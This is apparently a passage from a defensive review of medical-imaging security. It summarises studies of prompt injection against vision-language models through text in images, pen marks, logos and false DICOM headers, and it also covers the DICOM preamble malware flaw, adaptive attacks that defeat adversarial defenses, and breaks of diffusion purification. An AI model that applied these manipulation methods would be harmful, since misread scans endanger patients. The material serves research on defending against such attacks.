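SynthCheX images are entirely synthetic. An attacker may instead alter part of a real scan, as CT-GAN does, which leaves far fewer traces. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this kind of forgery. They collected 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain MRIs and retinal photographs, and used ten image-editing models to make 30,000 images with disease added and 30,000 with disease removed.

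MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model for detecting altered medical images, draws a box around any suspicious region, explains what looks wrong and then gives a verdict. It was correct on 99.2% of the test images. Accuracy was still 93.9% when the training data excluded images from four of the editing models, and 95.9% when it excluded all images with added disease. A radiologist can check the boxed region, but the box's average overlap with the altered region was only 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that gave only a verdict was slightly more accurate.

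The detector did much worse in a later test meant to resemble real use. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026), who had both worked on the original detector, found that it wrongly rejected 40% of authentic scans. It was 77% accurate on images from an unfamiliar generator and 59% accurate on images that had been through the resizing, printing and recompression common in practice. Shahriyar and colleagues found that it called 178 of 300 genuine chest X-rays fake. Their test was harsh because they enlarged small images to fit the model and used wholly synthetic fakes rather than edited scans. Even so, two separate teams found false-alarm rates of 40% or more.

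Chen and Feng then tried to improve the detector without retraining it. In each of 20 rounds, the system examined 40 images with known answers, reviewed its mistakes, and proposed written reminders or small image-analysis programs for later use. It kept only the changes that passed a test on separate images. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% on clean images and from 59.0% to 70.5% on distorted ones. The share of authentic scans it wrongly rejected fell from 40% to 20%, and one variant reached 9%.

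A 20% false-alarm rate would still mean about 2,000 false alarms in the example of 10,000 images. The method also needs images already known to be forged or genuine, and a hospital rarely knows which of its incoming scans are forged. It would probably have to make its own forgeries, which might not resemble an attacker's.

### How well radiologists recognize generated X-rays

Radiologists, the obvious people to check an image that a classifier flags, can miss generated X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, describes a study in its journal *Radiology* that tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them generated. Without knowing the study's purpose, the radiologists first rated the technical quality of images from a set that included ChatGPT-generated X-rays. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything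 unusual, 41% of the radiologists identified AI-generated images, which ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports as 7 of the 17.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they classified an average of 75% of the ChatGPT set correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. They averaged 70% on a second set, with chest X-rays from a specialized generator called RoentGen. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 56% and 85% on the ChatGPT set, according to ReachMD.

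The fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures. Radiologists can learn to look for these signs, but newer generators may not produce them. The *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine* reports that the radiologists diagnosed the fake and real X-rays about equally well, with roughly 92% accuracy. A fake X-ray can therefore show a disease clearly and convincingly enough for a radiologist to diagnose it, even though no patient has it.

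*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists reviewed 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 generated ones without knowing the proportions. They recognized only 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the real images synthetic. At these rates, they would catch four or five of the ten fakes among the 10,000 images in the earlier example and raise about 760 false alarms.

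The radiologists recognized 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a description and a real, healthy X-ray. They did better when they saw a fake they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease and had to say which one was generated, but a hospital rarely has such a pair.

### Keeping the record of origin separate

Shahriyar and colleagues built a small registry, a database of each image's claimed origin, to show how an archive could avoid relying on how images look. Each entry has separate fields for the quality-check result, the classifier's prediction, and whether outside evidence supports the claimed origin. The last field can be "verified", "unsupported" or "unknown". The entry also states the image's declared purpose, such as a clinical record or synthetic training data. To verify a claim, the registry checks a signed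 record of the examination that is tied to the exact file by its hash.

The team tested the registry on eight X-rays. They combined these with different claims and purposes to make 24 submissions, and ran each submission under three sets of rules. Used alone, the registry rejected every unsupported claim of a clinical examination and accepted synthetic images that the submitter had declared as training data. When the team also required verified examinations to pass the pixel checks, the number accepted fell from all four to two.

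Another test had one archive import another's records. A lax import program recorded the submitter's claim as trusted even if the evidence was missing. A stricter program recomputed the file's hash and left the status as "unknown" when it couldn't confirm the evidence.

This experiment shows that the software followed its rules, but eight images are too few to estimate how often such a registry would make mistakes. The team also didn't connect it to a hospital's PACS or to scanners that sign their images. Although rejecting every unverified examination worked perfectly in the laboratory, an archive that did this would reject nearly all of its genuine submissions until signed records become common.

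### Why the status should be "unknown"

A hospital that can't demand proof of origin still has to record how it classifies an image that arrives without it. "Fake" would usually be wrong, since missing signatures are normal and, when fakes are rare, even a flagged image is much more likely to be genuine. If a hospital or insurer labels a real X-ray fake, the patient may lose treatment or be accused of fraud. *Déjà VAE* gives this kind of harm as a reason to use detectors carefully.

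Labeling an image "genuine" because it passed screening overstates the evidence. In Shahriyar and colleagues' test, 152 synthetic X-rays passed both pixel checks, and a real X-ray of the wrong patient would have no synthetic traces to detect. A pass does lower the risk. In the example with 10 fakes in 10,000, the chance that an image is fake falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,000 after the classifier passes it. But that figure assumes fakes like those in the test, and a determined forger would look for a generator that the classifier misses. The label may also stay with the image for years, and a researcher who receives it then might not learn that the only evidence was a classifier's score.

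"Unknown" describes what the hospital knows about an image's origin, and staff can change it when they learn more. Suppose a patient brings an unsigned chest X-ray on disc from another hospital. The software records that the image passed the quality check, that the classifier didn't flag it, and that its origin is unknown, along with the classifier's version and threshold. A radiologist can still read the X-ray. If the other hospital then sends its own copy directly and the pixels match, the status becomes "verified". If that hospital has no record of the examination, "unsupported" is the better entry, because someone has checked the claimed origin and found no record to support it.

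## Removing hidden instructions and false metadata

Hospitals often have to read images whose origin they can't confirm. Before giving such an image to a vision-language model, a hospital can remove the parts of the file most likely to mislead the model, mainly text in the image and header. Signed files need the same treatment, because a scanner will sign a file even if its label is wrong.

An older image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns scores for a fixed list of findings. It may learn to associate a mark with a disease, but it can't follow written instructions. A vision-language model divides the picture into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these numbers together with the words of the user's question. It can also read writing inside the picture, because its training images included captions, signs and labels. Nothing in this design reliably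 separates the user's request from words that came with the data. A false label such as "benign" can also change the answer, even though it isn't an instruction.

### When writing outweighs the picture

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They added an instruction to overlook the cancer, either in the written request or in an image. The models missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers without the instruction and between 57% and 92% with it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny writing that a person could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear writing, but faint writing was less effective on the two Claude models.

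The team then tried asking the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content, and doing both. None of these defenses protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking it to behave ethically reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 magnified photographs of moles, half of them melanomas. The models were 58% to 62% accurate on the original photographs. Adding one wrong word, "benign" or "malign", to a corner of the picture, the file's metadata, or both reduced accuracy to between 0% and 1.9%. This is a worst case, because an attacker would have to know the correct diagnosis to choose the wrong word every time.

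A clinic would have struggled to notice such an attack from the models' behavior, because their stated confidence hardly changed and repeated queries produced the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of cases. The models contradicted themselves more often on the original photographs, so asking again would have made the manipulated answers look more reliable than the answers to the originals.

Misleading text can also come from hospital staff doing their jobs. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues surveyed five German pathology institutions for *A pen mark is all you need* and found pen marks on 18.1% of slides. About two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The team tested three models on slides with a correct label, a false label or no label. Average accuracy on unlabeled slides was between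 31% and 64%, depending on the task. All three models scored 0% with false labels and between 84% and 100% with correct ones, so a hospital that tests a model on labeled slides may be measuring only how well it reads the labels.

A logo had nearly the same effect. The researchers invented a prostate cancer center and an ovarian cancer center, and placed each center's logo on slides of the other cancer. No model got more than 9% right. Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks made no significant difference overall.

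*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on radiology images. OCR, or optical character recognition, converts writing in an image into text. The researchers asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumor. When they added a visible radiology report to the images, specificity, the share of healthy scans that a model correctly calls healthy, fell to zero for every model. The attack's median success rate was 0.97.

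Text that people couldn't see had a median success rate of 0.57. A defensive prompt reduced this only to 0.44. The false-alarm rates need some care, because the models were poor at the task to begin with:

| Condition | Median accuracy | Median share of healthy scans called tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Invisible text | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Invisible text with defensive prompt | 0.56 | 0.67 |

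The defensive prompt recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Three of the ten models still classified every healthy scan as showing a tumor. None had been validated for clinical diagnosis, so the figures don't predict how an approved product would perform.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning is no more dependable. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put a false "no bleeding" message over surgical videos that showed bleeding. When the models had to assess color, flow, source and quantity before answering, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, but GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. Some of the messages imitated the device information normally shown on a surgical screen, so a surgeon might not notice anything odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, with 93% accuracy when the message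 was disguised this way.

### A false header before or after the answer

A vision-language model could also check whether a scan and its header agree. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested this with pairs of CT series, each pair computed from the same examination. Software that measures a nodule's growth needs series that cover the intended anatomy. Avelar took 60 matching pairs from a US lung screening trial and made defective versions by cutting slices from one end, removing some from the middle, or shifting each series' range. The models had to accept complete, matching pairs and reject the rest. The recorded position of every slice determined the correct answer.

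Claude Haiku 5.5 refused nearly all the defective pairs when given only the image. Avelar then added a one-line header summary that falsely described each pair as complete. Haiku admitted 2% of the defective pairs it had previously refused when the header came with the image, and 91% when the header came after its answer.

The table gives the results for three models. In the aligned view, both series share one scale and missing slices appear black. In the native view, the model has to find the defect from the anatomy and the position labels.

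| Model and view | Good pairs refused, image only | Defects admitted, header with image | Defects admitted, header after answer | Header after answer, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, aligned | 55% | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Haiku 5.5, native | 38% | 35% | 99% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, aligned | 33% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, native | 2% | 1% | 74% | 0% |
| Nemotron, aligned | 17% | 43% | 100% | 1% |
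| Nemotron, native | 4% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

Showing the header and image together is safer than showing the header later, but Nemotron's results suggest that doing so is a poor safeguard by itself. The pattern also held for 24 pairs that Avelar had not edited and that had real mismatches.

A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so being questioned doesn't by itself explain why the models changed their answers. When the two Claude models saw the false header first and the image second, the image corrected 98% to 100% of the resulting errors. The models usually followed whichever evidence came last. This is a problem for hospital agents, which may look at a scan and then query the archive for its metadata. When Avelar delivered the false header as the output of a software tool, it still overturned between 52% and 99% of the correct refusals.

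The warning in the last column said that the header might be wrong and that "if the image and the header disagree, trust the image". It worked well against headers that hid a defect, but Haiku still refused 95% or 96% of good pairs when a header falsely described them as truncated. With an accurate header, the warning also raised Nemotron's false refusals from 0% to 12%. A hospital may prefer false refusals to missed defects, but an attacker could use them to delay scans.

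This warning worked much better than the prompts in the pen-mark and MRI experiments. The models are newer, which may explain part of the difference. The header was also separate text that the prompt could refer to directly, whereas writing in an image reaches the model mixed with the anatomy.

Avelar's simplest check, a short program, worked better than any of the models. It compared how far the two series extended and how their brightness varied from row to row, then refused the pair if they differed by more than 3%. It missed one of 360 views of edited defects and none of 48 views of real mismatches. False text can't influence the program because it doesn't read headers or labels. It does only this one job, but a hospital can write similar checks for other faults and use the vision-language model only for questions that need one.

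### Clearing the preamble

The hospital should clean a copy of the file. Before cleaning, it verifies any signature, because cleaning, like de-identification, can invalidate it. It then stores the original and the result of the check. Radiologists can keep using the original while the model receives the cleaned copy.

Every DICOM file starts with a 128-byte preamble whose contents the standard does not specify. This lets one file serve two formats, such as DICOM and TIFF, which is useful for digital microscope slides. It also lets an attacker put the beginning of a Windows program there, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-11687*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. The file is still a valid medical image, but it can also be executed as a program. Hospitals' anti-malware software often skips medical images. The preamble can also hold the start of a Linux program, according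 to GCVE's *CVE-2019-11687* (2019), a record updated in June 2026.

Such a file could give an attacker control of the machine that cleans or converts scans, even though the file itself doesn't mislead the model directly. The attacker could then change any of those scans.

DICOM's *Part 10 Format security considerations* (2020) offers two main remedies. Software can check that the preamble contains only zeros or the start of a recognized format, or it can overwrite all 128 bytes. Overwriting removes anything hidden in the preamble, but malicious code may remain elsewhere in the file, especially in manufacturers' private fields, where another flaw could activate it. DICOM therefore also recommends looking for executable content throughout the file.

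Clearing the preamble stops a dual-format slide from opening in software that expects TIFF, so a pathology department should probably check the preamble instead. A CT service can normally clear it. Clearing the preamble also changes the hash of the whole file, but a DICOM signature stays valid because it covers data elements, which don't include the preamble.

DICOM's traditional network protocol doesn't transmit the preamble, as DICOM's *Security* explains, so the danger comes from discs, uploads and stored files. Buyers can check how a product handles the preamble in the supplier's conformance statement. DICOM's *Media Storage and File Format for Media Interchange* (2024) requires that statement to describe any cleaning and validation.

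### Allowing only listed header fields

A hospital can list the few header fields its software needs and withhold the rest, since it can't list every dangerous entry. The pixel-conversion software and the vision-language model need different lists, because the conversion software needs the slope and intercept but the model doesn't once the image is converted.

A list for chest CT might look like this:

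| Header content | Conversion software | Vision-language model | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice position and orientation | Allow | Give a summary computed from the slices | Slices end up in the wrong order |
| Pixel spacing | Allow | Allow as a number | Measurements lose their scale |
| Slope and intercept | Allow | Withhold | Soft tissue can look like bone |
| Patient's name and number | Keep in a separate record | Withhold | The result can reach the wrong patient |
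| Descriptions and comments | Withhold | Withhold, or have staff enter the relevant facts | The model may not know about earlier surgery |
| Private fields | Allow only if the supplier documents a need | Withhold | Some scanners' images may convert incorrectly |
| Signatures and original identifiers | Verify, then keep with the original | Withhold | Nobody can trace the copy to its source |

Cleaning can remove clinically important metadata. Suppose a scan's pixel spacing is 0.7 mm and a nodule is 12 pixels wide, so its true width is 8.4 mm. If cleaning removes the spacing and the software assumes 1 mm, the nodule measures 12 mm and may appear to have grown since the last scan.

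The cleaning software should also check the type of each value it allows. A decimal number in DICOM can have at most 16 characters, too few for a sentence even if the software fails to reject letters. A long-text field, by contrast, can hold 10,240 characters. Replacing free text with codes from a short list removes most of the opportunity to hide instructions there, though a permitted code can still be wrong.

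No published trial seems to have tested header allow-lists against hidden instructions. The closest measurements come from a 2024 contest in removing patients' personal information from DICOM files. Jiang, Xie and Wan (2025) report in *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* that their program performed 99.92% of the required actions correctly and placed second among the ten teams that finished. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) describes another entry, with an estimated overall score of 99.81%. A version using only fixed rules removed all names of patients, staff and hospitals but failed on about 1% of personal information, nearly always addresses. Machine learning reduced those failures but deleted much more harmless text.

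These scores are encouraging for ordinary fields but less so for free text. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), the report on the contest, found one type of action involving free text that no team performed correctly in every image. The teams were looking for names, dates and addresses, and a sentence telling a model to report normal lungs contains none of these. A program could therefore earn a perfect score for de-identification and leave that sentence in place.

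### Checking the remaining fields against the scan

An allowed field can contain a false value. The cleaning software should calculate what it can from the scan itself instead of trusting a summary. Slice positions are a good example. If *z*ᵢ is the position of slice *i* and *d* is the normal distance between slices, the number missing after slice *i* is:

$$m_i = \frac{z_{i+1} - z_i}{d} - 1$$

Suppose a chest CT had 300 slices, 1 mm apart, at positions 0 to 299 mm. If someone deletes the 30 slices from 120 to 149 mm, the positions jump from 119 to 150 mm. Dividing that 31 mm gap by the 1 mm spacing and subtracting 1 gives 30 missing slices, even if a summary field still lists the total as 300.

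This calculation can't detect slices missing from either end, because the remaining positions are still evenly spaced. To detect those, the software needs a second series for comparison, as Avelar's program had, or a check that the images include the top and bottom of the lungs. An attacker might also renumber the positions to hide a gap. The anatomy would then change abruptly between neighboring slices, which comparing their pixels may reveal.

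Software can also estimate from the pixels whether a chest X-ray is a frontal or side view and compare the result with the header. In a CT scan, it can detect a badly wrong intercept by checking whether air measures about −1000 HU after conversion. These checks can't confirm a patient's name or the examination date, so the hospital still has to compare both with the appointment record.

When software's estimate disagrees with a file's header, the software should report the disagreement and keep both versions. If it automatically changes the header to match, a wrong estimate will overwrite accurate information, which is a particular danger with rare anatomy. A few people have their heart on the right side of the chest, and a program that mirrored their X-rays to put the heart on the left would introduce an error that a radiologist might not have made.

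If the check also uses a vision-language model, Avelar's results support withholding the header from it. If the model must see the header, the hospital should add the warning and test the model with the header arriving in the same order as in real use.

### Finding and masking writing in the picture

Burned-in text is part of an image's pixels, so no header filter can remove it. It is common in ultrasound images and screenshots but rare in ordinary CT slices, so almost any writing on a CT slice is a reason to stop and inspect the image.

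Software usually finds the areas of an image that contain writing, reads them, and decides which to cover. Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) tested this process on burned-in personal information in *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*. Their best system, which used GPT-4o to classify the text, found about 99% of the personal information in 1,000 images with artificial labels. It found 98.5% in 550 images with labels resembling those from a hospital viewer, missing about 21 of 1,428 items. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, found about 85%, and more than a quarter of the items it flagged weren't personal information.

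Tiny characters caused many of the mistakes. For example, the software read the date 20160730 as 28168730. Using a large model to read the text as well as judge it made processing 19% to 76% slower and didn't consistently improve the results. Delay doesn't necessarily rule out the method, though, since a cloud version using Gemini 2.5 Flash processed 1,000 images in 128 seconds by handling many at once.

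A defense against hidden instructions can be stricter than a privacy filter because it doesn't need to decide whether a word is personal. It can mask all writing except markers on a short list. But it also has to find writing deliberately made hard to detect. Cisco researchers found that text in degraded images can evade OCR and still be read by a vision-language model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models*. The 98.5% figure comes from labels that nobody was trying to hide, so it would probably be lower against an attacker.

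A search for hidden text should at least cover the exact image the model will receive. Windowing and resizing can make faint writing easier or harder to see, so checking only the original file may miss it.

Experiments outside medicine offer some evidence on alternatives to masking all text in an image. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a separate model extracted the text from each image, and the main model received it with added framing in the prompt. This reduced attack success rates on three models from 47%, 47% and 85% to 21%, 6% and 5%. Asking the extraction model to remove suspected instructions, without the framing, was less effective and left attack success rates of 38%, 19% and 46%. These results are probably optimistic because the attackers prepared their images without knowing about either defense. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of body-worn cameras, scores each piece of text for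 suspicion and masks only the riskiest. It warns that excessive masking can remove useful information.

Masking text in a medical image can remove the L or R marker that shows which side of the body is pictured. Without it, a mirrored X-ray of a left knee looks like a right knee. Ultrasound images often contain measurement lines and a scale, and masking these can make the image impossible to measure. Masks can also cover anatomy. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* shows one image in which the software mistook part of the body for text and altered it, and another in which it removed a patient's last name but left the first. The contest included too few images with burned-in text to estimate how common such errors are.

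A reasonable rule is to cover writing in the margins, pass a verified side marker to the model as a code, and send the image to a person if any writing overlaps the body. The software should cover writing with a plain black box rather than generated tissue, which would look better but could erase a real nodule or add a false one, and the radiologist wouldn't know where to look. The hospital should store each box's position with the model's result so that a radiologist can see which areas the model never received.

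### Keeping outside text from widening an agent's permissions

Some misleading text will get through, but limiting what an agent can do after reading it reduces the damage. At the 2026 radiology congress, Kelly proposed that an agent's permissions should drop to those of the author of whatever it reads. Without such a rule, the agent acts with the hospital's privileges, so a stranger's letter could trigger actions that the stranger could never take. AuntMinnieEurope says an agent may be able to delete, order and schedule.

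Taken literally, the rule would make an agent much less useful. An outside doctor can't write in the hospital's records, so an agent that has read the doctor's letter couldn't either. A more practical version lets the agent write drafts but requires a staff member to approve them. The hospital could also have a separate model with no permissions read the letter and return only items on a set list, such as the date and the side of the body, so that the main agent never sees the letter's wording.

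*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checks on an agent's actions help. Six agents worked through 48 invented cases in which they summarized findings, prepared notes for cancer meetings or updated follow-up recommendations. Most cases also had a version with a misleading outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The documents contained false statements but no instructions, so the main experiment doesn't measure protection against prompt injection.

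Every agent had ordinary limits on what it could access and change, but 19.4% of attempts still ended with a serious error in the record. When fixed rules checked such things as whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination, the rate was 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Also having a language model review each proposed entry brought the rate down to 13.2%. With all the checks in place, serious errors still occurred in 17.4% of attempts that involved a misleading document.

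The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant attempts, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it. An entry can come from an authorized agent, cite a real letter, follow every rule and still name the wrong lung. Using a larger model as the reviewer didn't reduce errors further in the two agents tested.

Eminovic and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the reviewing model stopped 24 of 25 scripted actions that followed injected instructions. This suggests such checks may be better at catching strange actions than plausible falsehoods, but 25 scripted examples can't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who knew about them.

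About two-thirds of the actions that the full set of checks blocked were correct. These mistaken blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. In a hospital, some of those blocks would take up a person's time. More than half of the serious errors arose when an agent reported a task as finished, so that is a good point to require a person's approval. The person should see the hospital's own report beside the outside letter, since the agent's summary may already contain the letter's mistake.

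## Filtering and flagging perturbed pixels

Software can cover a false label because it sits in one part of an image, but an adversarial perturbation usually changes most of the pixels slightly, so there is no single region to cover. A hospital can instead filter the whole image just before the model processes it, or run a detector that flags images on which the model behaves unusually.

### Smoothing and compression

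Many perturbations make one pixel slightly brighter and the next slightly darker. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighborhood, so these changes partly cancel. Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 100, and an attacker changes the values to 103, 97, 103, 97 and so on. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbors gives values of 99 and 101, which reduces the perturbation from 3 to 1.

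The same filter weakens small findings. If a calcium deposit one pixel wide has the value 160 on a background of 100, averaging reduces it to 120, so its contrast also falls by two-thirds. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, warn that the regions that matter for a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels, so filtering is riskier for medical images than for everyday photographs. Smoothing also does not remove a perturbation that brightens a whole area by 3, because the average rises by 3 too.

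A recent test on chest X-rays found little benefit from smoothing or JPEG compression, although both discard fine detail and so ought to weaken pixel perturbations. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that detect several diseases at once. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.799 on the original images. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a disease higher than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Three standard attacks that directly alter pixels reduced the classifier's AUROC to about 0.5, and neither smoothing nor JPEG compression raised it by more than 0.04.

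The team's own attack uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray with subtle changes in texture and structure. It reduced the score to 0.444, which smoothing raised only to 0.458 and JPEG compression to 0.465. In this multi-disease test, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of the redrawn images. Some of the others may therefore have shown different findings, which no filter could correct. Pal and colleagues don't report recomputing any attack with a filter in place, so an attacker who knew about the filter might lower the scores further.

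Compression looks more effective in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025), which used everyday pictures. Under a simple one-step attack, an ordinary network was 62.72% accurate and one retrained on compressed images was 81.59% accurate. But both networks received the same perturbed images, apparently computed for the ordinary one, so part of the difference may be because the attack wasn't designed for the retrained network.

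The filter's position in the pipeline also matters. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who perturbs an image after compression, and argues that compression makes this attack stronger. A hospital that compresses scans for storage gives an intruder in the archive this opportunity. A defensive filter, like a signature check, should therefore run on the same machine as the model.

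### The five defenses that Levy and colleagues attacked

By 2021 researchers had published more elaborate defenses for medical images and reported good results. In 2022 Levy and colleagues rebuilt five of them, repeated the original attacks, and then designed new attacks tailored to each defense, keeping the perturbations as faint as those in the original tests.

- The MGM detector examines the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, just before it gives an answer. On genuine images these numbers form a cluster, and the detector flags any image that falls far outside it. The adaptive attack adjusted each image to fool the classifier and stay near the center of the cluster at the same time.
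- GMM uses a separate cluster for each diagnosis, along with a classifier trained on perturbed images. The attack first pushed the image away from its true diagnosis, then moved it into the cluster of a wrong one.
- The ensemble averages the answers of several networks, on the theory that one perturbation is unlikely to fool them all. Levy and colleagues computed a perturbation for each network and averaged the perturbations.
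- The denoiser is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and rebuilds it. Its inventors trained it on noisy images so that it would keep the anatomy and drop the noise. They had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues trained their own copies of the system and used perturbations that fooled the copies.
- The RBF defense adds layers that respond to how close their inputs are to learned reference points, which should make small changes matter less. The attack used many small steps and kept the best result from several methods.

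The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the two RBF rows marked "outline". Those give the overlap between the region the model outlined and the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Defense and images | Clean images | Original attack, no defense | Original attack, with defense | Adaptive attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung CT slices | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
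| Denoiser, chest X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF, chest X-rays | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM, chest X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF, brain MRI (outline) | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin photographs (outline) | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

MGM and the ensemble looked nearly perfect until the attacker accounted for them, then failed almost completely. Across the six classification tests, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy by about 50 points more than the original attack had. RBF and GMM were somewhat more robust, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of computing gradients through them. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and most attacks follow it. A defense that only hides the gradient may fail once an attacker finds another way to estimate it.

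The MGM detector's 95.2% on clean images probably reflects its calibration, since Levy and colleagues set it to flag 5% of them. On chest X-rays, the RBF defense did worse under the original attack than no defense. Levy and colleagues couldn't obtain its inventors' code and used a different underlying network, so their version may not reproduce the defense faithfully. They also replaced the network in the ensemble because the published design performed poorly on their images.

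These results come from defenses and networks that are several years old, so they don't show how a current product would perform. They remain useful as a warning about test results. If Levy and colleagues had repeated only the original attacks, a hospital could reasonably have bought the MGM detector based on its 90.4% result.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a filter called DiffPure. It mixes random noise into the incoming image and then has the diffusion model remove all the noise, including, ideally, the attacker's. Hospitals could put such a filter in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. If *x* is the incoming image and *ε* is random noise, the noisy image is:

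$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

A smaller *α* means more noise. At *α* = 0.9, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A typical test perturbation changes each pixel by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise hides it. The noise also hides faint anatomy, which the diffusion model must fill in from what it learned in training.

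In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured how far perturbed images were from their clean originals before and after purification, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny everyday pictures. The distance was 1.08 units before purification and 3.64 units afterwards, so purification produces a similar picture rather than restoring the original. It also brings two slightly different inputs closer together if the filter uses the same random numbers for both. This shrinking gives some protection because it leaves the attacker less room to change the model's answer.

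A redrawn ear is harmless in a photograph of a dog, but redrawing a chest X-ray carries the same danger as covering text with generated tissue, and it affects the whole image rather than a few masked areas.

Estimates of DiffPure's protection have fallen as the tests have improved. Of these CIFAR-10 figures, the first three come from Yuezhang and Wei's review of earlier work, and the rest from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). The classifiers and settings varied, so small differences mean little.

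| How the test worked | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original 2022 evaluation | 70.64% |
| More accurate gradients, averaged over the filter's randomness | 46.84% |
| Attacker knows the filter's random numbers | 16.8% |
| Attack counts as successful if any of 10 purifications fails | 17.19% |
| Classifier takes a majority vote over 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Majority vote, against slowly varying perturbations | 2.73% to 3.13% |

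People disagree about whether protection that depends on the filter's randomness counts as robustness. In Yuezhang and Wei's experiment, accuracy under attack was 71.9% when the filter drew fresh random numbers and 23.7% when the attacker knew them in advance. They regard only the lower figure as genuine robustness. But a real attacker wouldn't normally know the numbers, so the higher figure is still relevant to a hospital that processes each scan once.

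Attackers can often try again. If a perturbed image has a 10% chance of fooling the model on each random purification, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With the same image, a majority vote over ten purifications would almost never fail. Kassis and colleagues recommend such a vote, which raised accuracy under attack but failed against perturbations that change neighboring pixels together. These perturbations look more like natural variation, and random noise doesn't mask them.

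Kassis and colleagues also argue that an attacker can target the purifier itself, because it is a neural network too and a suitable input can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. Earlier researchers missed much of this weakness because they calculated gradients incorrectly. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, had a reported accuracy of about 92% under attack. With correct gradients, its accuracy fell to 2.73–4.3% when a single failed purification counted as a success for the attacker, and to 25.78–27.73% with a majority vote.

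Newer methods therefore need careful reading. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of its protection to operations that block gradients from reaching the attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025), which reviews such defenses, points out that making gradients hard to compute does not necessarily make a model robust.

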